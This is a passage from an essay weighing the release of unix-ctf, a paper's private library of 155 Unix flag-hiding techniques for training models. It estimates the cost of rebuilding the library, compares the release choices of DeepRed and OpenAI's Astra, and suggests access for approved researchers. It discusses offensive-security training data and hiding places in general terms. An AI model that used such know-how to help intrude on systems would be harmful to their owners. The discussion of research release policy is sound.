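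The paper includes a detailed account of the method, the names of all 155 techniques, six worked examples with code, two solved sessions and the rubrics for the model judges. Another team could build a similar library from this, because the method starts from a target technique and most of the names, such as `crontab_user` and `jpeg_exif_comment`, describe one.

The paper doesn't give a dollar cost, but its yield allows a rough estimate of the work. If each attempt has an 87.5% chance of producing working scripts, two attempts at each of the 155 techniques would cover about 153 of them. At up to ten turns per attempt, those 310 attempts would take at most 3,100 turns of Claude Opus 4.7, plus the cheaper rewriting by Haiku. Failures probably cluster in the difficult techniques, so covering that many would take somewhat more work. A team would also need to build the base image and the grader,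 which is ordinary engineering.

Withholding the scripts is therefore a small obstacle to anyone able to train a model. It is a larger one for people who have computing power but little expertise, since good training data can greatly improve a small model, as it did the 4B model that Normann and colleagues trained. But their tasks taught the model to take over a system, while unix-ctf teaches a model to find things. No published test shows that training on unix-ctf makes a model better at breaking into systems.

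The private library may even be more useful to defenders than to intruders. A password that an administrator left behind is usually in an ordinary place, such as a configuration file or a command history, so an intruder looking for it gains little from knowing about extended attributes or program build IDs. An investigator looking for something that an intruder hid on purpose has to check the unusual places too, because the intruder could have used any of them.

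Secrecy also means that other researchers can't repeat the training on the same tasks, check how many flags the base64 shortcut finds, or see whether the warm-started model's examples included held-out techniques. If a team rebuilt the library and got a different result, it couldn't tell whether the training or the scripts caused the difference. The paper doesn't mention the one scientific benefit of secrecy, which is that it keeps the tasks out of other models' training data, so they remain usable as a test.

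Projects with more dangerous material have handled release differently. Al-Kaswan and colleagues released DeepRed in full, including its evaluation logs, although its tasks involve breaking into systems. OpenAI is withholding the details of Astra's zero-days while the affected software may still be unpatched. Its reason for secrecy is stronger because those details could enable an immediate attack, whereas the unix-ctf techniques rely on documented features that nobody is going to patch.

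Access for approved researchers would be a reasonable compromise. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this kind of access for a far more capable tool. Everyone can use Fable. Organisations with a legitimate need in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model without Fable's strong safeguards in those fields.

Bradway and colleagues could also release part of the library, because the security argument hardly applies to the roughly 48 techniques that involve text tools, encodings and compressed archives. They could publish the results for each held-out technique, and the number of variants that a simple search solves, without releasing any scripts.
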